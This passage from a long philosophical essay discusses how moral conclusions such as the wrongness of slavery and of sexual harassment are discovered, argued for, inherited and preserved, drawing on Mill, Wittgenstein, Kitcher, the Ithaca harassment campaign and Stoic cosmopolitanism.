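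### What could make the difference

Harman argues that true moral testimony can give a person knowledge but that false moral testimony never justifies a belief, because ordinary life already gives everyone too much evidence against it. The planter's child knew that his own pain was bad, could see other people in pain, and knew what it would mean to lose his mother. On this view his belief was not justified and the pupil's is, although the same kind of people taught them.

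Brown gives this some support when he says the campaign against the slave trade made visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about. But Harman concedes that false beliefs about non-moral facts can justify a false moral conclusion, and the child had heard that Black people could not look after themselves. She can answer that this would not justify slavery unless one may also own people who can't look after themselves. The child had reason to reject that claim, since nobody proposed to sell his elderly grandfather. It is harder to accept that almost everyone for thousands of years had sufficient evidence against slavery and missed it. Harman replies that people can have evidence without noticing what it supports, and she calls her proposal speculative. A critic could fairly ask how evidence that so few people noticed differs from evidence they didn't have.

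The two beliefs also differ in how they have stood up to challenge. Defenders of slavery protected their view from criticism. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an appeal urging enslaved people to resist. Copies reached Savannah, and Georgia's legislature made it a capital crime to circulate writings that might incite the enslaved to rebel. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office. A belief that survives because its critics face death for publishing has not been tested. In Britain, by contrast, the belief that slavery is wrong spread despite open opposition from people with money and seats in Parliament.

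In the United States, though, a war settled the matter, and the proslavery side had done well in the argument over the Bible. The practical claim that a society can live without slaves has most clearly survived challenge, and people in many countries have now tested it. Wilson thinks people learned collectively that slavery is wrong, through discussion, observation, protest and experiment. She compares this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which humanity knows even though many individuals don't.

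The most important difference between the planter's child and today's pupil is whose testimony shaped their beliefs. Nearly everything the planter's child believed about slavery came from people who profited from it. Southern courts generally did not let Black people testify against white people, and an enslaved person who complained to her master's son risked a whipping. Today's pupil lives in a society that has heard from Equiano, Douglass and thousands of others who had been slaves. Harman and Sliwa both argue that people who suffer a particular kind of wrong are often better at recognising it, so leaving them out makes testimony about that wrong less reliable.

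Someone could object that this argument is circular, because it gives weight to the testimony of enslaved people only if one already thinks that they count. But slaveholders claimed above all that the people they enslaved were contented and better off than free workers, and they had silenced those most able to confirm or deny this. No moral premise is needed to see that this evidence is flawed, just as none is needed to see that a survey of working conditions is flawed if it questions only the managers.

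These tests work better for slavery than for many other moral questions. Wilson expects later generations to be appalled by today's prisons and call centres, and we can't say that common opinion about either has survived comparable scrutiny. Some of those affected by a moral question also can't testify. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elizabeth Anderson's *Moral bias and corrective practices*, a critic of her emphasis on resistance points out that animals and people not yet born have no voice. So Eleanor can't get testimony from animals about whether eating meat is wrong, and she may take longer to find out than the pupil does.

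### Mill's dead dogma

Even if the pupil knows that slavery is wrong, her knowledge might be of a poor kind. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warned that unless people discuss an opinion fully and often, it becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He thought they would forget the grounds for the opinion and eventually its meaning. For example, he wrote that most Christians of his time sincerely said that the poor are blessed, but hardly any of them let it affect what they did.

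Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as humanity improved, and he thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of uncontested truths. This is close to the claim that moral progress is cumulative. But he also thought that people who never have to defend a truth lose their best way of understanding it. He wanted teachers to make up for this by putting the difficulties to learners as forcefully as a real opponent would.

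The case of slavery partly bears out Mill's warning. An auction of human beings would horrify almost anyone, so the conclusion that slavery is wrong is not dead. But many American pupils don't know the history behind it, and California's vote on prison labour suggests that people react strongly to the word "slavery" and much less reliably to closely related cases. Hills would say that they lack understanding, and Mill's remedy would probably help. A Black pupil should not have to hear her classmates argue that she could be property, but a teacher can avoid that by setting slaveholders' own arguments as history and asking the class to find what is wrong with them.

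### Certainties that nobody argued for

Mill assumes that a belief is better when the believer can defend it. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned this in the notes that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He observed that people can doubt some things only because they hold others fixed, which he compared to the hinges on which a door turns. For example, someone checking the date of a battle does not first check that the earth existed last week. Nobody reaches such certainties by argument. Wittgenstein wrote that "the child learns by believing the adult" and that "doubt comes after belief."

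Nigel Pleasants (2015) applies this to ethics in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*. He follows Wittgenstein in using the word "knowledge" only for beliefs that people can justify, challenge and doubt. He argues that the wrongness of killing innocent people is a basic moral certainty rather than knowledge in this sense. People show this certainty in how they live, and their other moral judgements depend on it. Pleasants thinks that philosophers' explanations of why killing is wrong, such as that it deprives the victim of a future, are all less certain than what they are meant to support. As *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist* summarises his view, no reasonable moral agent can doubt such a certainty. On this account, it would be a mistake to ask the pupil for her grounds, and her silence would not be a sign of dead dogma.

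Critics reply that these certainties belong to particular cultures and periods. *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties* adds that even the rule against killing innocent people has many exceptions, and uses two cases of euthanasia to show that people can seriously question it. Whichever side is right about killing, the wrongness of slavery can't be a certainty built into human life, and if it is a hinge now it must have become one, because reasonable people doubted it and argued about it for generations.

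Wittgenstein compared a person's picture of the world to a river, whose bed guides the water but can itself shift over time. He thought that statements people once had to test could harden into part of the bed. This describes well what happened to the belief that slavery is wrong between Woolman's essay and the Universal Declaration. But mistakes can be part of the bed too, as the acceptance of slavery was in Aristotle's Athens, so the fact that people hold a belief firmly is no evidence that it is true.

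Pleasants's account is therefore more convincing about how the pupil holds her belief than about what entitles her to it. If she meets a clever defender of slavery and can't find the flaw in his argument, she is right to assume that there is one, as she would be with a proof that one equals two. A planter's son who came across Walker's pamphlet might have dismissed it in the same way. But the pupil can go to a library, read the defences of slavery and what former slaves said in reply, and find out whether her confidence was justified. That kind of checking was harder in Georgia, which had made it a capital crime to circulate Walker's pamphlet.

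## Who does the moral work that everyone else inherits?

A pupil who goes to a library to check her belief about slavery depends on work that other people did long ago. Former slaves described what their owners had done to them, abolitionists published these accounts, and librarians kept the books. Few people did more than one of these things, and most people who now hold the belief did none.

Philosophers sometimes call this a division of moral labour, but they also use the phrase for an older idea about justice. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the principles of justice for institutions differ from those for individuals. Courts, taxes and schools should keep the distribution of income and opportunity fair. A shopkeeper who obeys the law can then run her business and favour her own children without asking at every sale whether society is just. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls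 and Liberalism*, explains that Rawls judges all a society's basic institutions by one standard. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler describes the division as a way to accommodate different values, since people care about equality as well as their own families and projects. He denies that it is an excuse for greed.

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy accepts that leaving most of the work of justice to institutions is convenient, but argues that the same basic principles apply to individuals. For example, if surgeons will work hard only for very high pay, poor patients may be worse off even though every surgeon obeys the law.

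The claim that people inherit moral conclusions depends on a division of intellectual labour, in which different people and institutions discover, argue for, preserve, teach and apply those conclusions. Rawls and his critics disagree about a separate question, who must act to make a society just.

### Elms, gold and a molecule

The model for this comes from the study of language. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the difference. Similarly, people who wear or sell gold rings rely on the few who can test whether the metal is gold. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate.

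Using some moral words depends partly on other people's expertise. In an example from Karen Jones, Peter opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. He recognises blatant cases, and sometimes sees a subtler one when somebody explains it, but he cannot apply the word "sexist" to new cases himself. He relies on the women he lives with for that, as Putnam relied on botanists to tell elms from beeches.

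Putnam pointed out that people can buy gold without testing it themselves when few people sell fakes and experts are easy to consult. Neither condition holds reliably for morality. Planters had a strong interest in passing off slavery as kindness, and anyone who doubted them had no laboratory test that could settle the matter.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide the work of discovery. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models, so each chemist, reasoning sensibly for herself, uses X-rays. If X-rays fail, nobody will have tried models.

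Kitcher worked out how many chemists should use each method. Suppose that a method's chance of success with *n* workers is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited workers and *k* measures how much each extra worker helps. Suppose also that the two methods cannot both succeed. If there are *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

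With 100 chemists, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.05, the best split is 57 to 43. The community then has an 83 per cent chance of finding the structure, compared with 60 per cent if everyone uses X-rays.

Reformers also rarely know in advance which approach will work, so they too can benefit from a split. Kitcher also thinks chemistry was better off because Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston after nearly everyone else had abandoned it, but this is harder to apply to morality. Priestley's stubbornness did little harm. A community may gain from a person who keeps arguing for a discredited moral view, as Mill thought, but not from one who keeps practising it.

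### A wrong without a name

The history of sexual harassment shows the whole process within about a dozen years. In 1974 the journalist Lin Farley taught a course on women and work at Cornell University. Scholars had written little on the subject, so she asked the women in her class to talk about their own jobs. According to Carrie Baker's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (2005), every one of them had left or lost a job because of how men behaved.

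Soon afterwards Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, asked Farley's office for help. She had worked for a Cornell professor and resigned after the strain of fending off his sexual advances made her ill. The state denied her unemployment benefits because it considered her reasons "personal".

Farley and two colleagues planned a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. Their press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), contains one of the first printed uses of the phrase "sexual harassment". CapRadio instead traces the phrase to Farley's testimony before New York City's Human Rights Commission that month, and the University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment* traces it to her discussions at Cornell the year before. In the press release, Wood said that a boss's pinching and leering were as intolerable as poor lighting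 or bad ventilation. Her comparison treated the problem as a working condition, and employers were already responsible for working conditions.

On 4 May, 275 women came to the meeting in pouring rain. The transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), records Farley telling them that "there is no expert on this" apart from their own experience. One speaker, Connie Korbel, said she could not remember a job without sexual harassment, but had realised this only while listening to Farley. She had once waited tables for a man who held back her wages until the end of the evening so she would have to stay. The bartenders would pretend a car wouldn't start to give her a way out. At the time she had told herself that a man could hardly be blamed for trying.

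Korbel had always known what her employer did and that she hated it, since she used to feel sick before work. But she had not seen it as one wrong that happened to many people until she heard other women describe the same thing.

### Lawsuits, a theory and a training film

Some women had already gone to court without the phrase "sexual harassment." Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race or sex, and several women who had lost their jobs for refusing a boss's sexual advances argued that this was sex discrimination. Baker reports that between 1974 and 1976 six federal district courts issued opinions on such claims, and five rejected them. Judges said these were private matters between individuals and had nothing to do with employment.

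Three of the six plaintiffs, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were Black. Barnes and Williams worked for government agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and the women drew on earlier rulings that racial harassment at work was illegal. They applied the civil rights movement's conclusion to sexual harassment, which the movement had not addressed. Williams won in April 1976, and appeal courts began to reverse the other plaintiffs' defeats in 1977.

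The law on sexual harassment was already changing before the lawyer Catharine MacKinnon, who is often credited with creating it, published her book on the subject. *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979) argued that harassment is a matter of men's power over women at work and therefore a form of sex discrimination. Lynn Wehrli, a campaigner in Massachusetts, had put forward a similar theory of power in her 1976 master's thesis, and two appeal courts had accepted the claim that harassment is sex discrimination in 1977. MacKinnon had been in touch with the Ithaca group, and she later helped write the brief in the case that settled the law.

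Women in mines and on building sites broadened the idea by pointing out that co-workers could make a job unbearable without any boss demanding sex. Lawyers call this a hostile environment. In Kentucky, for example, male miners stripped a colleague, Frieda Myers, and covered her in grease. After hearings in Congress in 1979, the federal agency that enforces Title VII adopted guidelines against both kinds of harassment. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a case brought by bank employee Mechelle Vinson, the Supreme Court agreed that both were illegal. In a 2014 interview quoted in the Valley News, MacKinnon said that the law lets survivors feel they are "not to blame and not alone".

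The campaigners had also divided over method, rather like Kitcher's chemists. Farley's group relied mainly on the law, while Wehrli's doubted that courts would help and ran a telephone hotline and counselling. In 1976, with five of the six courts against the campaigners, Wehrli's group had good evidence for its doubts. If everyone had acted on that evidence, nobody would have brought the appeals.

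Employers then began to teach the conclusion routinely. The federal government's personnel office designed a training programme that private firms copied, and Farley told WNYC Studios that nearly every large American corporation showed its staff a film called *The Workplace Hustle*. She was not pleased with the result, saying that "sexual harassment" had become "a phrase that we don't really understand". A new employee today can complete an online course, sign the policy and follow it for forty years without hearing of Wood, Barnes or Vinson.

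### What philosophers contribute

No moral philosopher plays a leading part in Baker's history. This is awkward for Peter Singer's 1972 argument that moral philosophers are plausibly moral experts. According to *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar 2021), Singer's reasons are that philosophers judge arguments better, understand moral concepts more clearly, know the main moral theories and spend far more time on moral questions.

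Lohmar adds an argument that begins with ordinary decisions. Someone unsure how much to give to charity reads about it, looks for bias in her own thinking and talks to friends. She does this because she expects her later self to judge the question better. If a few weeks of thought can improve her judgment, it seems likely that years of trained thought and criticism from colleagues would do more. Lohmar concludes that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person, though not necessarily as reliable as doctors or engineers.

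But the amount of disagreement among philosophers limits how reliable they can be. If experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong. In the podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, Pierson and Gibert discuss this with McGrath, who compares Singer, a utilitarian, with the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Both are highly trained, but their theories give different answers. This adds to her worry that reliable advisers are hard to identify, and a person with poor moral judgement will tend to choose a poor adviser. But McGrath says that experts would be easier to identify if moral theorists came to agree. Lohmar could also reply that philosophers may disagree on the hardest questions and still do better than other people on the rest.

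Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, makes the more modest claim that moral philosophers are well placed to be weak moral experts, who know several serious positions and can reliably work out what each implies. He distinguishes them from strong experts, who know which position is correct. One philosopher might explain in a newspaper what someone should eat if pleasure and pain are what matter, and another might do the same for rights. Readers then weigh each theory together with its implications and decide for themselves, which avoids the problem of taking a moral verdict on trust.

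The philosopher Kai Nielsen doubted that even this is a special skill, since a lawyer, a novelist or a historian can think just as carefully. Mintz-Woo largely agrees, but replies that philosophers know more about moral theories. The harassment cases support Nielsen's view. The most important inference was that if the law forbids an employer to tolerate abuse of workers because of their race, it should also forbid tolerating abuse because of their sex. Weak experts are supposed to draw out implications of this kind, but it was an equal-rights employee and her lawyers who drew this one.

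When people see what their views imply, they can still accept conclusions they ought to reject. When abolitionists argued that the case for slavery would also justify enslaving white workers, George Fitzhugh, who defended slavery, agreed. Philosophers have perhaps helped more by keeping arguments clear and available for others to use later. Peter Peckard did this unknowingly when he set the essay question that led Thomas Clarkson to abolition.

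### Those who suffer the wrong

If people who suffer a wrong are often better at recognising it, perhaps others should simply accept what they say about it. James Chamberlain's *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (2024) begins with a conversation in an English prison where he was teaching philosophy. A prisoner he calls Nick told him that not being offered a boiled egg in several years was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, although he could not fully explain what the injustice was.

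He thinks he was right to do so. A free man who imagines going without boiled eggs thinks the loss trivial, because he leaves out the other ways a prisoner lacks control over his life. People outside a marginalised group usually can't tell how one small harm adds to the rest. Chamberlain therefore argues, following Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams, that outsiders have a duty to accept what members tell them about the wrongs they experience, unless there is good reason not to. For example, if Peter's flatmates accused only the non-white men they knew of sexism, he should consider whether racial prejudice had influenced them.

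David Borman agrees that people should accept such testimony but rejects the idea that marginalised people have a special advantage. He thinks everyone understands their own interests best. Chamberlain replies with a case in which men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. Both groups know how it feels to be affected, but the women also know what it was like when employers shut them out, so they are better placed to judge whether the change is unjust.

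Chamberlain uses sexual harassment as evidence for his view, because women worked out what the wrong was by talking to one another, starting by trusting each other's sense that something was wrong. The Ithaca transcript supports him, but it also shows that suffering a wrong is not enough to make someone recognise it. Korbel had endured harassment for years without recognising it as a wrong, and Farley told the meeting that women in local factories were arguing on both sides of the issue. An outsider who wanted to defer to the women of Ithaca would first have had to decide which of them to believe.

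Chamberlain advises philosophers to start from trust and then examine the question together with the people affected. The organisers did something similar when Karen Sauvigné asked the audience to hear each speaker without challenging her and kept comments for an open session afterwards. Such trust concerns whether a kind of conduct is wrong and does not settle whether a particular man did it. In 1977 a federal court accepted that sexual harassment of students could break the law on sex discrimination in education. Pamela Price, the Yale student whose claim went to trial, said a professor had offered her an A for sex, and she lost her case, but the principle the court had accepted survived.

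### What is left for the person who inherits

An employee who inherits the rules on harassment does not need to repeat this work, but she still has to recognise a breach. Korbel's bartenders noticed what the restaurant owner was doing and helped her avoid him, but they had no rule to appeal to. A bartender today has one, though it helps only if someone in his position uses it.

Written rules also never list every case. Janet Oestreich, a waitress quoted in the 1975 press release, complained about customers, on whose tips she depended. Someone who had learned only that bosses must not proposition their staff might not think of customers, but someone who knew it was wrong because a man was using a woman's need for her wages against her would see the similarity at once. Applying a conclusion to new cases can then extend it, as when the Yale students applied a rule about workplaces to a university.

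Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, explain why a second-hand reason is less useful than it looks. A union member may know, because a colleague he trusts told him, that he should strike out of solidarity. But if he doesn't see why solidarity outweighs other considerations this time, he will have to ask again next time.

They still give him a part in the decision, because a moral community has to decide things together as well as discover what is right, and it can't exclude everyone who lacks expertise on the matter. Moral competence is also uneven, so a person who judges fairness well in public life may miss unfairness in his own family. A good participant therefore knows where her judgement is weak and trusts others there. Jones and Schroeter give the example of a dean on a hiring committee who can't see why the philosophers think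 one candidate's work is the best, and so threatens to block the appointment. He regards the threat as intellectual honesty. A man on a disciplinary panel who has never felt threatened at work could make the same mistake about a complaint of harassment.

Someone also has to keep the reasons available for people who will need them later. Sauvigné told the Ithaca meeting that the organisers were taping the speakers to have a permanent record. She kept the 68-page transcript among her papers in Brooklyn, and Baker published it thirty years later. Most people will never read it, and they don't need to as long as it remains available.

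### Choosing not to know

Dividing up moral work can also give people an excuse. In 1994 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that a practice lasts only because people keep it going, often by refusing to consider whether it might be wrong. She described this as affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. She was answering philosophers who hold that a person's culture can make him unable to see that a practice such as slavery is wrong, and therefore not to blame for it. A clear example of affected ignorance comes from the American House of Representatives, whose rules from 1836 to 1844 required it to set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them.

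Harman goes further and argues that a false moral belief never makes a wrongdoer blameless, however sincerely he holds it. The philosopher Susan Wolf presents the hardest case for both of them. She imagines JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up adoring his father and becomes as cruel as he is. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. That is plausible for a child, but most slaveholders were not in JoJo's position, since they knew that many people condemned slavery. Historians can also investigate Moody-Adams's question by looking for signs that people took trouble to avoid finding out. For example, a legislature's vote not to read petitions suggests that its members already had a fair idea of what the petitions said.

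Relying on others makes this kind of avoidance easier, because the question always seems to be somebody else's job. A manager who hears that a salesman keeps touching the receptionist can say that complaints go to the personnel department, which can say that it has received none. Both have followed the procedure, but the receptionist is no better off. American law partly removes this excuse by making an employer liable for harassment between co-workers if it knew or should have known about it and did not act.

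No one can investigate every moral conclusion they rely on, so trusting others is not in itself affected ignorance. An employee who follows the harassment policy without knowing its history has not avoided learning anything. But if the receptionist tried to tell her what was happening and she replied that it was a matter for the personnel department, she would be choosing not to know.

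## Why did Stoic cosmopolitanism and other well-argued ideas fail to take hold?

People can avoid a moral question, as the House of Representatives did when it set aside petitions against slavery. They can also admire a good answer and change very little. Many educated Romans did this with cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings belong to one moral community, whatever their city, nation or status. Its best-known ancient defenders were the Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC. Stoicism remained influential for about five hundred years and won over a Roman emperor, but Rome kept enslaving people.

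### One law and one city

The Stoic argument goes roughly as follows:

1. All human beings share in reason.
2. Reason tells people what they ought and ought not to do, and true law is simply right reason.
3. So all human beings live under the same law.
4. A city is a group of people whom a law puts in order.
5. So all human beings belong to one city, which is the world.

Eric Brown's *The Stoic Invention of Cosmopolitan Politics* explains that by "law" the Stoics meant right reason, not government decrees. They denied that any existing community was truly a city, because none lived by right reason. They thought the universe was a city because a divine reason ordered it, and that all people were relatives because each had a share of that reason. Cicero, who was not a Stoic but explained much of their ethics in Latin, wrote that there is "no difference in kind between man and man".

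The first step has a hidden difficulty, because someone can have the capacity to reason and use it badly. The early Stoics thought that hardly anyone used it well. Zeno reportedly wrote in his *Republic*, a lost work on the ideal society, that only virtuous people were citizens, friends or free. Later Stoics seem to have given more weight to the capacity itself, which allowed everyone to count as a citizen.

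The Stoics also knew that people don't naturally feel as close to strangers as to their families. Lisa Hill (2015), in *Classical Stoicism and the Birth of a Global Ethics*, quotes Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD who pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles. The smallest contains his own mind and body, and the next his parents, siblings, wife and children. Further out come other relatives, neighbours and fellow citizens, and the largest circle contains the whole human race. Hierocles said a good person should try "to draw the circles together somehow toward the centre", and suggested calling cousins brothers and uncles fathers. Hill thinks the Stoics wanted people to feel the same about everyone, but this advice is more modest, because a man who moves every group one circle inwards still cares more for his children than for a stranger.

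Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the later third century BC, thought people had a duty to help others because they were human, wherever they lived. Since good laws and advice can improve many lives at once, he recommended going into politics, at home or abroad. Eric Brown points out that the kings Chrysippus mentioned as worth advising were a Scythian and a ruler on the Black Sea, both far from Athens. According to Hill, however, no Stoic proposed a world government.

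### Did the argument condemn slavery?

If everyone is a citizen of one city under one law, it seems to follow that nobody may own anyone else. The writer Donald Robertson, in *Did Stoicism Condemn Slavery?*, argues that some Stoics drew this conclusion. His most direct evidence comes from Diogenes Laertius, who summarised Stoic doctrines in the third century AD. Diogenes distinguishes three kinds of slavery: a bad person's slavery to his passions, being subject to another person, and being another person's property. He then mentions the mastery that goes with the last two and says that "this too is evil", using a Greek word that the Stoics applied to vice. Robertson traces the judgement to Zeno or Chrysippus. If he is right, a founder of the school condemned slaveholding, but the evidence is a single clause written about five centuries later, and it gives no argument.

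Dio Chrysostom, an orator who had studied under a Stoic in the first century AD, gives a much fuller argument. In one of his speeches he describes a dispute about how anyone becomes a slave. Owners buy slaves, inherit them or raise the children of slaves they already have, but all these methods require that somebody was already a slave. The first slaves must have been free people who were captured. Capturing a free person gives the captor no just claim, so the buyer gets none from him, and neither do the buyer's heirs. It follows that nobody is justly a slave.

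This is a good argument, even for someone who doesn't believe in a rational universe. It resembles the ordinary rule that a person who buys stolen goods does not become their rightful owner. But Dio ends his speech by suggesting that "free" and "slave" properly describe good and bad characters, whatever a person's legal status, rather than by asking owners to free anyone.

Epictetus, a Stoic teacher and former slave, argued along similar lines. He rebuked a master for losing his temper when a slave brought lukewarm water, and told him that his slaves were his brothers and the children of Zeus. When the master objected that he had bought them, Epictetus told him to stop looking to the "wretched laws of dead men". Robertson reads this as an attack on the law of slavery. In the London Review of Books' *I have gorgeous hair*, the classicist Emily Wilson replies that Epictetus thought slavery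 would always exist, never suggested that owning people was evil, and sometimes called runaway slaves cowards. Her reading fits his teaching better, because the lesson of the story is that the master should control his temper.

The most famous Stoic text on slavery is Seneca's letter to a friend, *On Master and Slave*. He describes slaves who have to stand hungry and silent all night while their master overeats, and who are beaten if they cough. He says slaves come from the same stock as their owners, breathe the same air and die the same death. He then writes, "I do not wish to involve myself in too large a question", and advises his friend to treat his inferiors as he would want his betters to treat him. Seneca applies the Golden Rule within a hierarchy, urging masters to be kind but taking for granted that there will be masters.

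### Why freedom did not count as a good

Stoic ethics made it easier to hold cosmopolitan views without opposing slavery. The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else "indifferent", including health and wealth, though they thought it reasonable to prefer health to sickness. According to Deming's *Slavery and Freedom as Stoic Indifferents*, they also classed freedom and slavery as indifferent.

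The effect is clearest when this doctrine is combined with Chrysippus's view that helping people means restraining their vice and promoting their virtue. His reason was that other advantages can harm someone who uses them foolishly. On this view, teaching a slave philosophy might make him a better person, but freeing him would give him only an outward advantage, like a gift of money. The duty to help every human being therefore gave owners little reason to free their slaves. Seneca's letter shows how the same doctrine could also make slavery seem ordinary. "Show me a man who is not a slave," he wrote, and went on to list people who were slaves to lust, greed or ambition.

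But the doctrine did not force Stoics to accept slavery. They could have said that freedom is preferable to slavery, as health is to sickness. Deming finds no record that they did, but suspects that the early Stoics said it and that their successors dropped it to please upper-class Romans. His evidence is indirect, from Philo of Alexandria and St Paul, so this is a conjecture. Stoics also had a stronger argument. They thought a thief does wrong even though money is indifferent, because stealing is unjust and injustice is a vice. Someone who accepted Dio's argument about captives could have condemned slaveholding in the same way, as a vice in the owner, without deciding whether it harmed the slave.

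### A philosophy for senators and an emperor

Stoicism spread widely among upper-class Romans as a way of life. It taught them to control anger, face death calmly and do their duty in public office. Stoics also gained political influence. Panaetius advised the general Scipio Aemilianus, Seneca advised Nero, and Marcus Aurelius ruled the empire from 161 to 180. Hill writes that Musonius Rufus, who taught that people should disobey an order to do wrong, was banished more than once for his activities.

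Stoic cosmopolitanism had little effect on how Roman emperors governed slavery. Robertson describes how Antoninus Pius made owners stand trial for killing a slave, and how his successor, Marcus, made it easier for slaves to gain freedom that their owners had promised. Surviving legal collections cite one of Marcus's rulings nearly twenty times. But Marcus also told officials to help owners find runaways, punished anyone who hid them and opened even his own estates to searches. Robertson argues that an emperor who tried to abolish slavery would have risked his throne. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why Marcus helped owners recover people who had escaped.

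In 212 the emperor Caracalla made nearly all free inhabitants of the empire Roman citizens. This was the closest the ancient world came to making everyone citizens of one city, but it excluded slaves. The historian Cassius Dio thought Caracalla did it to make more people pay tax.

Keith Bradley's *The Bitter Chain of Slavery* examines Seneca's passing remarks about slaves. Seneca mentioned, without any sign of distress, a slave being burned alive for a crime, and he took it for granted that a master might beat slaves while going over his accounts. Bradley explains such attitudes partly by the fact that Romans had no concept of universal rights and regarded freedom as a privilege that had value because others lacked it. Many freed slaves bought slaves of their own, and their tombs often provide for people they had freed in turn.

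### Against nature and perfectly legal

In 533 the emperor Justinian issued the *Digest*, a collection of extracts from Roman jurists, most of whom had lived in the first three centuries AD. One extract quotes the opening of Chrysippus's book on law. In another, Florentinus defines slavery as an institution of the "law of nations" (the rules that Romans thought all peoples shared) by which one person becomes another's property "against nature". Ulpian wrote that slaves did not count as persons in civil law, but that "natural law regards all men as equal", in the translation given in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*.

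When these jurists called slavery contrary to nature, they were explaining where it came from, not calling for reform. The description did not invalidate any owner's claim. Justinian's textbook for law students, as Łukasz Korporowicz notes, also teaches that everyone is free by natural law and that slavery comes from the law of nations. The same students could learn how to sue over a runaway slave. About a quarter of the extracts in the *Digest* deal with slavery, and most settle practical questions such as who owns a slave's child.

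Jakob Stagl (2023), in *Favor libertatis*, argues that the jurists cared more about freedom than this suggests. *Favor libertatis* was a principle that judges should decide doubtful cases in favour of a slave's freedom. In one case, an owner's will said that his slave Stichus should go free and receive a farm when a man called Titius turned thirty, but Titius died first. The jurist Julian decided that Stichus would still go free on the date when Titius would have turned thirty, but would not get the farm, because the principle applied only to freedom.

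Stagl finds 43 texts that cite the principle and estimates that about 500 originally relied on it. He calls the principle a menace to slavery itself, which seems too strong. He reached his estimate by multiplying the known cases by ten, based on his experience with a similar rule about dowries, and the principle applied mainly where somebody had already tried to free the slave or where it was unclear whether a person was a slave. It could free a slave whose owner had mentioned him in a will, but not one whom the will left out.

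### From the *Digest* to Somerset's case

Scholars in Italy began to study the *Digest* again around 1100, and lawyers across Europe learned from it for centuries. David Sedley's *The cosmic city* (1998) says that the Stoic idea of a moral law above local laws strongly influenced later theories of natural law. But accepting such a theory did not necessarily mean rejecting slavery. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius agreed in 1625 that nobody is a slave by nature, but thought that people could justly become slaves by agreement or as punishment for a crime. According to *Seventeenth-Century Jurists, Roman Law, and the Law of Slavery* (1993), later jurists were less critical of Roman rules on slavery because they admired Roman law as a whole.

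The idea had a practical effect in the case of James Somerset. Charles Stewart had bought Somerset in America and brought him to England, where Somerset ran away in 1771. Stewart had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Somerset's friends went to court to free him. In *Somerset v. Stewart*, the printed report of the case, his lawyer Francis Hargrave reviews writers on natural law. Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf had approved of enslaving captives in war, Montesquieu had allowed it only temporarily and for self-preservation, and John Locke was, Hargrave said, "absolutely against it". Hargrave overstated Locke's opposition. Locke thought a conqueror in a just war could enslave his captives, and he had owned shares in a slave-trading company.

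On 22 June 1772 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered Somerset's release. He called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law laid down by some authority rather than derived from reason or nature. The Roman jurists had said much the same, that slavery exists only because human law created it, but this changed little at Rome because Roman law supported slavery in detail. Mansfield could act on the idea because he found no law in England that allowed a master to do what Stewart had done.

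In an earlier case, Mansfield had said that he would prefer to leave the question unsettled, because he feared the consequences if owners lost slaves by bringing them to England. Miranda Kaufmann (2008), in *English Common Law, Slavery and*, notes that people thought his ruling had freed black slaves in Britain, though it was more limited. It stopped masters from forcing slaves out of the country, and it left slavery in the colonies alone because colonial law supported it. William Wiecek (1974), in *Somerset*, argues that the ruling still revived natural-law arguments against slavery, which American abolitionists later used.

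A plausible line of influence runs from Chrysippus through the *Digest* and Grotius to Hargrave, Somerset's lawyer, but Christian writers and English lawyers contributed at least as much to it. The Stoics helped to supply an argument that Hargrave could still find in books nearly two thousand years later.

### Four ideas that had to wait

Other moral ideas with good arguments behind them have also waited a long time, some of them with little or no influence on what came later:

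| Idea | Argument | What it lacked | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial concern, taught by Mozi and his followers in China from the fifth century BC | War and robbery happen because people care only for their own family or state, so everyone would be better off if each cared for others' too | Support from rulers after the Qin unified China in 221 BC | The school died out, and scholars restored its damaged text in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries |
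| Gregory of Nyssa's fourth homily on Ecclesiastes, around 380 | God made human beings free and in his own image, so no one has the right to buy them and no price would be enough | Any demand that the Church or the emperor forbid slavery | Modern historians recognised it as antiquity's most forceful attack on slaveholding |
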